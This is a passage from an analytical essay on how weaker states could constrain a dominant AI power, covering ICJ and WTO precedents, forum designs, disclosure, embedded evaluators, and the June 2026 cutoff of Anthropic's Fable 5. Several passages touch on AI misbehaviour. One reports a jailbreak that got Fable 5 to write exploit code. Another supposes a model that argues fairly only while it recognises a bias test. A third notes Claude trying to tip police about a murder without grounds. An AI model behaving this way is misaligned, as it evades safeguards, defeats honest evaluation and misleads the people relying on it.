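The court heard both sides on jurisdiction in October 1984. In November it ruled by fifteen votes to one, with the American judge dissenting, that it could hear the case, and unanimously that Nicaragua's application was admissible (ICJ, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, 1984). According to the ICJ (1986), the United States called the ruling plainly wrong in a letter of January 18, 1985, and took no further part in the case. Later that year it gave notice that it would withdraw its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

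The judges continued the case without the United States. In June 1986 the ICJ found, among other things, that American attacks on Nicaraguan territory and the trade embargo of May 1985 had breached a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The vote on this finding was twelve to three. A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

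Nicaragua had standing and an independent forum, but much less ability to suspend American actions while the case continued. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States in May 1984 to stop blocking the harbors in the meantime, but lawyers disagreed until 2001 about whether such interim orders were binding. The embargo had run for almost fourteen months by the time the court ruled against it. The court held that the United States owed compensation, which was a strong remedy on paper, but the United States did not comply.

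A forum's list of open cases does not show whether its closed cases were settled fairly, as Nicaragua's case against the United States illustrates. Nicaragua's voters elected a government friendlier to Washington in 1990, and in September 1991 it told the court that it did not wish to continue the case. According to the ICJ's case overview, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the United States welcomed this, and the court removed the case from its list on September 26. The United States never paid compensation.

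An assessor can look for signs of refusal to comply well before a final judgment. A strong state is preparing to refuse if it changes the terms on which it accepts a court's authority just as a case approaches, or if it stops sending lawyers after losing on jurisdiction. Another bad sign is a claimant dropping a case it has already won, especially if it needs the loser's aid.

The International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua v. United States had some effect, because refusing to comply damaged the United States diplomatically. In November 1986 the UN General Assembly voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance. But the United States was willing to accept that damage, and a superior AI power that expects to need other countries less and less would probably accept it too.

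### An appeals court without judges

The WTO's dispute system made rulings harder for the losing side to block than the ICJ's did. A government that objects to another's trade measure first asks for consultations. If those fail, it can request a panel, and either side can appeal the panel's report to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. A ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, rejects it.

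Any member of the World Trade Organization can block appointments to its Appellate Body. The United States did so until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void."

The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, to start filling the seats on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It argued that the body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also rejected the idea that the body should operate fully while members were still discussing reform.

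Anyone who accepts republican political theory should take the American complaint seriously, because a court that invents obligations and answers to nobody would itself hold uncontrolled power. But WTO rules already let three-quarters of the members adopt a binding interpretation of the agreements, so the United States could have tried to persuade the others to correct the judges. Instead, it blocked appointments, which deprived every member of a working appeal, including those that were content with the rulings.

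Brazil is challenging US duties at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States has imposed an additional duty of 25 percent on most Brazilian products and, after an investigation into forced labor, another of 12.5 percent. Consultations between the two governments on September 25, 2026, failed. In November Brazil asked for a panel, and the United States objected, although it said it remained willing to talk. WTO rules allow it to block only the first request. But if Brazil gets a panel and wins, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and the duties would stay in force in the meantime.

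Some WTO members have created a workaround, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants agree to send their appeals to arbitrators. At the November meeting, several governments encouraged others to join, according to the WTO. The arrangement covers only disputes between participants, and the United States is not one, so it works best among states that were already inclined to obey rulings.

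Even when the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had all its members, a small country could win a case and gain little. Antigua and Barbuda won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. When the United States didn't comply, an arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Higher tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antiguans more than Americans, so Antigua got permission to suspend American copyrights and patents instead, but it still couldn't get the market access it had won.

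Disabling a forum is harder to spot than disobeying it, because a state can do it without defying a ruling. It may also be lawful. Early signs include seats left vacant after judges' terms end, late budget contributions, and reform talks used to justify the vacancies. Later, appeals stop producing rulings and governments file fewer complaints.

A well-drafted treaty can largely prevent a state from disabling the court that hears cases against it. Judges can stay in office until their successors arrive, members can pay the budget several years ahead, and an outside official can appoint someone to any seat that stays empty for sixty days. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar appointment rule. When the Philippines brought a case against China in 2013 over the South China Sea, China refused to take part, so the president of a separate tribunal appointed the missing arbitrators.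 They ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China ignored the ruling. The rule kept China from blocking the case, though it could not make China comply. That is still an improvement, because other states can see and respond to open defiance more easily than to the disabling of a court.

### Decisions faster than hearings

Nicaragua waited about twenty-six months for its main judgment. Brazil took sixty days to get from failed consultations to a refused panel request. None of Marenia's three services could cope without the model for more than sixty days, so a right to challenge a decision would be of little use to them if the decision stayed in force during the challenge.

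Suspensive effect carries a risk, however. If an intruder really does control the tax office's servers, leaving the model running for several weeks could expose five million tax returns. One answer is to allow emergency suspensions that lapse after six hours unless a duty judge extends them. Even the cyber defense center could withstand a suspension of that length. Marenia would not have to find a lawyer in the middle of the night, because the superior power would have to go to the judge first and present its evidence.

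The number of decisions may be as much of a problem as their speed. An automated system might restrict Marenian users 400 times a week, by refusing queries or slowing down accounts, while the forum can hear five cases. A possible answer comes from Pettit's editors, who not only react to bad articles but also issue guidelines in advance so that fewer arrive. Pettit calls the equivalent for citizens proactive contestation. Before the automated system goes into service, Marenia could likewise challenge the rule that it will apply.

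The forum could then check whether the system keeps to the rule by examining fifty randomly chosen restrictions each month and suspending the system if more than five were unjustified. It would suspend the system about 95 percent of the time if a fifth of all restrictions were unjustified, but only about 4 percent of the time if one in twenty were. The superior power would therefore have little reason to fear the test as long as its system worked reasonably well.

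### Evidence that the challenger cannot see

The superior power may refuse to explain how it detected the intruder, claiming, sometimes correctly, that the explanation would reveal its methods. European judges faced a similar problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 because a UN Security Council committee had put him on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, largely because he had never seen the evidence and so could not answer it. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. Kadi's case supports Pettit's view that outsiders can exert some control over an international body, although Kadi waited seven years for his judgment.

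Britain and Canada use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally cannot discuss it with that person, so they may miss an innocent explanation that the person would have spotted. This is a serious handicap in a dispute about servers, where a Marenian engineer might know that the suspicious traffic was only the monthly backup.

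A better rule would let the superior power either show its evidence to the judges and a few security-cleared Marenian engineers, or keep it secret and not use it in the case. If nobody can follow the reasoning behind a model's warning, the judges should treat the warning as a tip and ask for evidence that people or other models can check, such as server logs. Otherwise the superior power could win any case by citing the output of a model that only it has.

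### Preparing a case on the other side's model

Marenia's lawyers would probably use a frontier model to search precedents, analyze the logs and draft arguments. If they rent it from the superior power, they may be showing their drafts to their opponent. The supplier could also make the model slightly worse at arguing against its home government, which would be hard to detect from the briefs it helps write. If the dispute is about a cut-off of access, the lawyers may lose the model when they need it. The judges have a similar problem if their clerks use the same model to summarize the evidence.

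Marenia can test for bias to some extent. It could write 200 short disputes in two versions that differ only in which country is the defendant, and have outside lawyers grade the model's arguments without knowing what the test is for. A consistent gap between the grades for the two versions would suggest bias. But a model that recognized the test might argue fairly only while it lasted. The test also would not show whether anyone was reading the drafts.

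An open-weight model on Marenia's own hardware would keep the drafts private and keep working during a cut-off, but it might be less capable than the superior power's best model, which matters most in technical disputes. The forum could reduce this disadvantage by giving both sides the same model and computing budget, on machines that neither side controls. Another supplier's frontier model could provide a second opinion. If that model came from the other superior power, however, Marenia should expect that government to take an interest in the case.

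### Designs for a forum

Marenia could seek one or more of four arrangements, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision and what happens while Marenia waits for it.

| Design | What Marenia can set in motion | Who decides | The disputed decision meanwhile | Only a hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Talks by a fixed date | The superior power | Stays in force | Yes |
| Arbitration | A panel, even if the superior power won't appoint its arbitrator | Independent arbitrators | Stays in force unless they order a pause | No, if the ruling is binding |
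| Joint council | A vote | Member governments | Stays in force until the vote | Yes, if the superior power has a veto |
| Automatic suspension | An immediate pause | Nobody, until a forum rules | Waits | No, but it needs a forum to end the pause |

Consultation is the easiest to obtain because it commits the superior power to little. Pettit admits that deliberation between grossly unequal parties may hide intimidation. Marenia's delegates might say that the superior power's reasons had convinced them when their real concern was next year's access. He replies that deliberation still shifts the burden of justification, because the stronger side has to offer reasons that others could accept rather than simply announce what it wants.

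The WTO shows how consultation works and how little it may achieve. The United States has repeatedly had to defend its position in front of the other members, and it has produced a list of 56 examples to support it. The list gives the other members something definite to examine and rebut, but the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are still empty. Consultation is a useful first step if it takes place in front of other governments and has a short deadline. Without a next step, it lets the stronger side delay, and an assessor can learn very little from an agreement reached in private.

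Arbitration gives the decision to a third party. For Marenia, it would require a standing panel that could meet within a day and an outsider to fill any empty seats, as in the South China Sea case. It would also require a rule preventing states from changing their acceptance of the panel's jurisdiction once a dispute had begun. Arbitrators are well suited to disputes about facts, such as whether an intruder was in the tax office's servers. They have less authority to decide what the security standard should be, because that is a political question.

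A joint council is better suited to that question, but its voting rules matter. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions require 85 percent of the votes. The United States holds about 16 percent, so it can block any of them alone, even though every member has a vote. Under similar rules, an AI council could hear Marenia's challenge, but the superior power could block it. If each of ten governments had one vote and seven votes could overturn a decision, no single government could block a challenge. But governments trade votes, and several might themselves depend on the superior power's models. It would be safer for the council to write the rules and leave individual cases to the arbitrators.

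Automatically suspending a challenged decision protects Marenia immediately and changes the superior power's incentives. If the decision stayed in force during the dispute, the superior power would gain from every delay and have a reason to leave the forum's seats empty. Under automatic suspension, an empty forum would leave the superior power's own decisions on hold, so it would want judges in place. The rule could therefore do more to keep a forum working than any promise to support it. However, the superior power's engineers would have to respect the suspension, unless a shutdown also required a code held by someone outside that power's control.

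Marenia could abuse automatic suspension by challenging every decision, including well-founded ones about real intruders. This would give it unchecked power over the superior power's security. The emergency exception would prevent the worst abuses, and the forum could withdraw automatic suspension for a year from any state that brought three baseless challenges. The forum would have to decide which challenges were baseless, because if the superior power decided, it could remove Marenia's protection whenever it liked.

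## What the superior power must disclose, and to whom

Enforceable limits and rights of challenge both require information that the superior AI power holds. Marenia needs this information to learn of decisions it could challenge, and its allies need it to detect breaches they could punish. Transparency alone does almost nothing to end domination, though governments and companies sometimes offer it in place of limits and rights of challenge.

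### A master behind glass

Suppose the superior power hides nothing, and a public website lists every service its companies run abroad, which official may shut each one down, and how long a shutdown takes. Marenia's health minister reads that a deputy secretary could switch off the hospitals' AI model in four minutes. The minister now has a precise answer to the change-of-will question, which is that nothing would stop a deputy secretary who turned hostile.

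Disclosure can even intimidate a weak state. Suppose the superior power publishes a test in which its newest model broke into a replica of a small country's tax system in forty minutes. The result is true and useful to anyone defending such a system. But it appears a week before Marenia's parliament votes on a tax on foreign AI companies, and several members who supported the tax now favor delaying it.

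Keeping the test secret would not have made Marenia freer, because the model could have broken in anyway. A government that knows nothing may also imagine something worse than the truth. The superior power could reduce the intimidation by giving Marenia a list of the flaws the model exploited, and time to fix them, before publishing the result.

Disclosure is most useful to states that already have some means of acting. It makes penalties more likely and lets states compare their experiences. Suppose twelve countries each lose a service for a few days, nine of them in the week after a vote that annoyed the superior power. Each of the nine might think its own case was a coincidence. But if the weeks after such votes make up a tenth of the year and the suspensions are unrelated to the votes, the chance that nine or more of the twelve suspensions would fall in those weeks is about one in six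 million. With a public list of suspensions, any of the countries could do that calculation and take it to a tribunal.

### Four kinds of information

Affected states need to know about the superior power's AI capabilities, its uses of AI against or within other states, its rules for withdrawing service, and incidents in which something went wrong. Not everyone needs the same detail, so material that would be dangerous to publish could go to a neutral inspector, a body that neither the superior power nor any one affected state controls.

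| | The public | Affected governments | A neutral inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for withdrawing service | The grounds, the notice period and who decides | The reasons in their own case | Any secret exceptions |
| Incidents | A summary after the repair | A warning within hours if their systems are involved | Full logs |
| Capabilities | General test results | Dangers to their own systems, with time to prepare | Full results, including for unreleased models |
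| Uses against or within other states | Yearly totals by type | Suspensions and alterations that affect them | Orders and informal requests to companies, with samples of the records |

The rules for withdrawal are the easiest to disclose. Knowing that a ministry must give fourteen months' notice doesn't help an attacker, so a superior power that keeps such rules secret probably wants to keep its discretion. The order of June 2026 came without detailed reasons, so allied governments had nothing specific to respond to.

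Incident reports are also feasible. President Trump's AI task force said on October 9, 2026, that developers must report security incidents with their models. Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had tried during testing to give police a tip about an unsolved murder, though it knew nothing about the case. If a model did something similar to a Marenian ministry, the ministry would need the same kind of report within hours.

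The uses of AI against other states matter most and are the hardest to discover. No government will hand over a list of its intrusions, but companies' records are a more promising source. American technology companies have published counts of government requests for user data for more than a decade, although the law lets them report only broad ranges for national security orders. An inspector could check similar records of government orders to suspend, alter or search a foreign customer's model. An intelligence agency working on its own hardware would leave no such records with a company, so Marenia would still have to watch its own networks.

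### Britain loses its early look, then regains it

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and risks of misuse. Testing before release gives Britain some time to prepare. In September 2026 the White House told American developers to stop sharing new models with the institute before release, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that the administration reversed the decision in October after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

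Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop, whereas the Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a request. The difference matters for a right of challenge because a court can examine an order, which has a legal basis, a date and a signature. A request may have none of these, though here it had much the same effect. A superior power should therefore have to disclose its informal requests to companies as well as its orders. Otherwise, it could avoid disclosure by making requests instead.

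The reversal was good news for Britain, and Narayan was hardly intimidated. He was due to warn in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But Britain regained access to the technology by persuading the White House, and nothing in the reports suggests that it gained a right to keep that access. If the White House changed its mind again, Narayan would have to start lobbying again. Marenia has no institute whose tests American companies value, and probably no minister the White House would respond to.

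A firmer arrangement would be a treaty that gave the institute access to each new model for a fixed period, perhaps thirty days. The superior power's law would have to protect companies that shared models during that period, even if an official asked them not to.

### Guests inside the companies

Outside assessors have recently gained much more access to the two leading American developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

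METR's first major assessment under the new access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to affected states because it bears on how fast the leader's margin is growing, and so on how long they can still enforce limits on the leader. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

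The assessors' access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and a speedup of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, and nobody with only the public version could have known that. METR also disagreed openly with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the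 models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms, set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, are narrower. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to give them more access than it first agreed to. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

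OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessing organizations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems to have the balance right. He welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

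The companies can also let these arrangements end. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally, so it could presumably withdraw it. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke at its discretion any authority METR had over it. Gyges also pointed to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees.

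None of these assessors is accountable to an affected state. Marenia can't ask METR to investigate a suspicious change in its hospitals' model, and it gets the same redacted report as everyone else. Most of the assessors' work concerns whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch them, so it wouldn't cover a government that deliberately used a well-behaved model against Marenia.

Apollo Research, METR and Transluce can all say publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions. This right is worth including in any treaty, because an inspector who had it could keep a secret without having to pretend that the secret did not matter.

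### A flaw in other countries' locks

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies describe them in a joint statement as no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

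The same cryptography may protect Marenia's tax returns, but its government knows very little about the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies' statement names no algorithm. It also describes two American notices of December 2 that are hard to reconcile. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A Marenian official deciding whether to pay for emergency repairs would want to know which notice to believe.

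Marenia does know the remedy, which is post-quantum cryptography. It is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics that the new findings don't affect. Suppose that Marenia has 1,200 old systems, 200 of which use the weak method, and can replace 50 a month. Replacing them all would take two years. If officials knew which method was weak, they could replace the 200 vulnerable systems first, in four months. Otherwise, the average vulnerable system would wait about a year. Even after a system is replaced, anyone who recorded its earlier traffic might still be able to decrypt it.

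The companies may well have acted responsibly, and the American government did warn everyone. But it learned of the weaknesses before other governments did and helped decide what they would be told. If the companies' reports contained enough detail to exploit the weaknesses, the American government could read Marenia's messages, and only its own restraint would protect Marenia until the repairs were finished.

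### The case for secrecy

The companies have strong reasons for secrecy. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to repair all of them, so publishing the method early would help attackers more. Anthropic also said it redacted METR's report because the evidence could speed up other AI developers. Affected states have some interest in preventing this, since a faster race could bring a decisive strategic advantage sooner. But withholding the evidence also suits Anthropic commercially, because it competes with those developers. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets.

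Sharing secrets in confidence with every government isn't a solution. If 190 governments each had a 1 percent chance of leaking the name of the weak method, the chance of at least one leak would be 85 percent.

But secrets of this kind don't stay secret forever. The joint statement warns that labs outside America are also doing research. Other countries may also steal what they can't discover. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. In that case, secrecy could leave Marenia ignorant of what the superior power's strongest rival knew.

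Suppose somebody else has a 5 percent chance of finding the cryptographic flaw each month. Marenia needs two years to finish its repairs, and the chance that somebody finds the flaw before then is 71 percent. If Marenia could repair the 200 vulnerable systems first, within four months, the chance that somebody finds the flaw before those systems are repaired would be 19 percent.

A neutral body could get most of this benefit without naming the weak method. It would compare Marenia's list of systems with the secret finding, then tell Marenia which 400 to replace first. Of these, 200 would be vulnerable and 200 would be decoys that use a sound method. Replacing them would take eight months, with a 34 percent chance that somebody else would find the flaw before then. If the list leaked, attackers would not know which of the two methods was weak, and they would still have to find the flaw.

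### Delay and inspection

The handling of ordinary software flaws shows how delayed disclosure can work. Researchers used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and the security company Wiz found it independently. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led the repairs while other companies prepared protections, before anyone published the details. OpenAI has since turned the experience into a five-stage plan. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that, under this plan, a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

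In the PHP case, the people responsible for fixing the flaw controlled who learned about it. The cryptographic findings, however, went first to a government that runs one of the world's most capable codebreaking agencies. The internet's cryptography has no single maintainer, but an international panel of cryptographers could control who learns of such findings.

Any delay in disclosure needs a fixed end. The superior power might have to release a finding after twenty-four months unless a panel that included affected states voted to extend the period. If the superior power could extend it alone, other states would again need its permission to see the finding. The right delay also depends on what the information is for. Learning of an intrusion five years later won't help Marenia's tax office recover, though officials may hesitate to approve an intrusion if they know it will be disclosed. By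 contrast, a hospital that is cut off has to be told why within days.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for inspecting secret sites. Before inspectors enter, a state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden serves no banned purpose. An AI inspector could similarly read a company's records of government orders in a locked room and tell Marenia only whether anyone had ordered a change to the AI model its hospitals use. Technical checks on chips and data centers would not reveal such an order.

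The convention also has weaknesses. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site, but none did in the first twenty-five years. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the head of the inspecting organization, José Bustani, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Strong states do have good reason to worry that inspections will be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and a superior AI power could fear that its rivals would recruit inspectors to do the same.

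The superior power should be able to reject individual inspectors for cause, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff, but a panel should review repeated rejections. The head of the inspecting body should serve a fixed term that no single state can cut short. Inspection would only provide facts, and Marenia would still need a forum or an alliance to act on them.

### Signs of token transparency

An assessor can often recognize token transparency by how a superior power behaves when the facts are embarrassing. If inspectors have published twenty reports and none contains a finding the superior power disliked, somebody is probably choosing which findings get published. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is a good sign. If METR's access shrank after its next critical report, that would be a bad sign, because it would mean Anthropic could punish candor by revoking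 access.

Affected states can check disclosures against their own records. If Marenia logged fourteen suspensions last year and the superior power's public list shows nine, the list is incomplete, and other countries should check it against their own records too. Nobody can verify a state's published number if the state refuses to say how it counted or to let anyone see the underlying orders.

A disclosure can be complete, permanent and accurate but still useless if it arrives too late for the receiving state to act on it. Suppose Marenia has ninety days to appeal the suspension of its tax office's model. If the superior power sends its full reasons on the ninety-first day, Marenia can no longer challenge them.

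## Access that cannot be withdrawn at will

A superior power that gave full and timely reasons could still shut down Marenia's hospitals if it could switch off their AI model whenever it liked. In June 2026 the United States cut its allies off from two of the world's most capable models. It restored access within three weeks and probably didn't mean to coerce anyone, but a guarantee of access has to prevent even this kind of cutoff.

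### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting access to two of its top AI models. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the company would need a license "until further notice" to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. It risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'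 nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models kept running.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The government had already used such letters to block chip sales to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, later told Congress that the letter had not needed sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

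The legal basis was shaky. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but his letter covered all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that someone who sends a prompt to a model never receives the model itself, and that Kessler's agency had classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument. A court might well have agreed, but probably not within the ten days that Marenia's hospitals could cope without access.

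The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, a trusted partner of both had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak". Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

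Later tests support Anthropic's position on the technical point. Researchers at Amazon, the partner, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

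Talks between Anthropic and the government ended the dispute. On June 26 Lutnick let an approved list of users have Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than a hundred US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to its most advanced new models, staff to help test them, and a significant amount of computing power.

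Foreign users regained access but got no protection against losing it again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access at will.

### A place on the trusted list

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the letter. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued there that safe access to the best models was in the interest of both Europe and the United States, because they already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). On the sidelines, delegates discussed with Lutnick a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne's *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*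 (2026)).

In a joint statement at the end of the summit, the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI, but they were still only discussing the scheme (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on access within weeks. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since then.

The scheme could have restored some allies' access sooner. But if the United States decided whom to trust, a partner would have to retain American trust to keep its access. Marenia's foreign minister would have one more reason to call the health minister before an awkward vote at the United Nations. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should be part of the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".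 If the partners helped write the criteria and an independent panel applied them, a government could lose access only for reasons it had accepted in advance.

That month the European Union could bargain with its entry into Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. It signed on June 23, according to ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, when the ban on its citizens was eleven days old and still in force. The next day Roberto Viola, the EU official who had asked for guaranteed access and not received it, warned that such limits fed fears that outsiders could switch critical technologies on and off (Dinzeo (2026), in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

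Membership of Pax Silica has not protected other countries either. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* lists Singapore among the first signatories. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department cited the risk that chips would be diverted, which may be a good reason, but Singapore now needs American permission for chips that it could buy without a license a month earlier.

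### How much the kill switch matters

Europeans call the power to shut off American technology a "kill switch". Reiners thinks their fears of it are overblown. In Reiners's view, the June order was a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool.

The facts mostly support this. Lutnick's order applied to every country and demanded nothing from foreign governments. It also hurt an American company that was preparing to go public, and he withdrew it after eighteen days. A government trying to coerce its allies would hardly have acted this way. Reiners is probably also right that Washington is unlikely to cut off a whole continent deliberately, because American companies would lose so much.

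The republican reply is that one department could remove foreigners' access by letter, without giving reasons or consulting anybody abroad, and that this matters whatever Washington's aim. Allies lost access because of a dispute between a company and its own government, and neither side needed the allies' consent to start or settle it.

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for this reply. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next AI developer cooperate with its officially voluntary reviews of new models. Kessler answered that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was talking about American companies, not foreign states. But a company that submits to a review because it remembers what happened in June is under the standby control that Pettit describes, and its foreign customers get whatever access the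 review leaves them. Reiners concedes much of this, writing that Washington wants allies to be loyal to American technology "while reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient".

The republican reply is weaker on how much harm the order did. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so no hospital could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models were still available. By the standard of Marenia's inventory, losing Fable 5 interfered with few sovereign liberties. But Lutnick could have named an older model in the same letter, which would have hurt far more customers.

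Reiners's argument about cost will probably also weaken with time. The June order was expensive because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to map which users and jurisdictions can reach such models, in case of further controls. Once suppliers and their customers have done this, the superior power could cut off Marenia alone, and the supplier would lose only 0.3 percent of its revenue.

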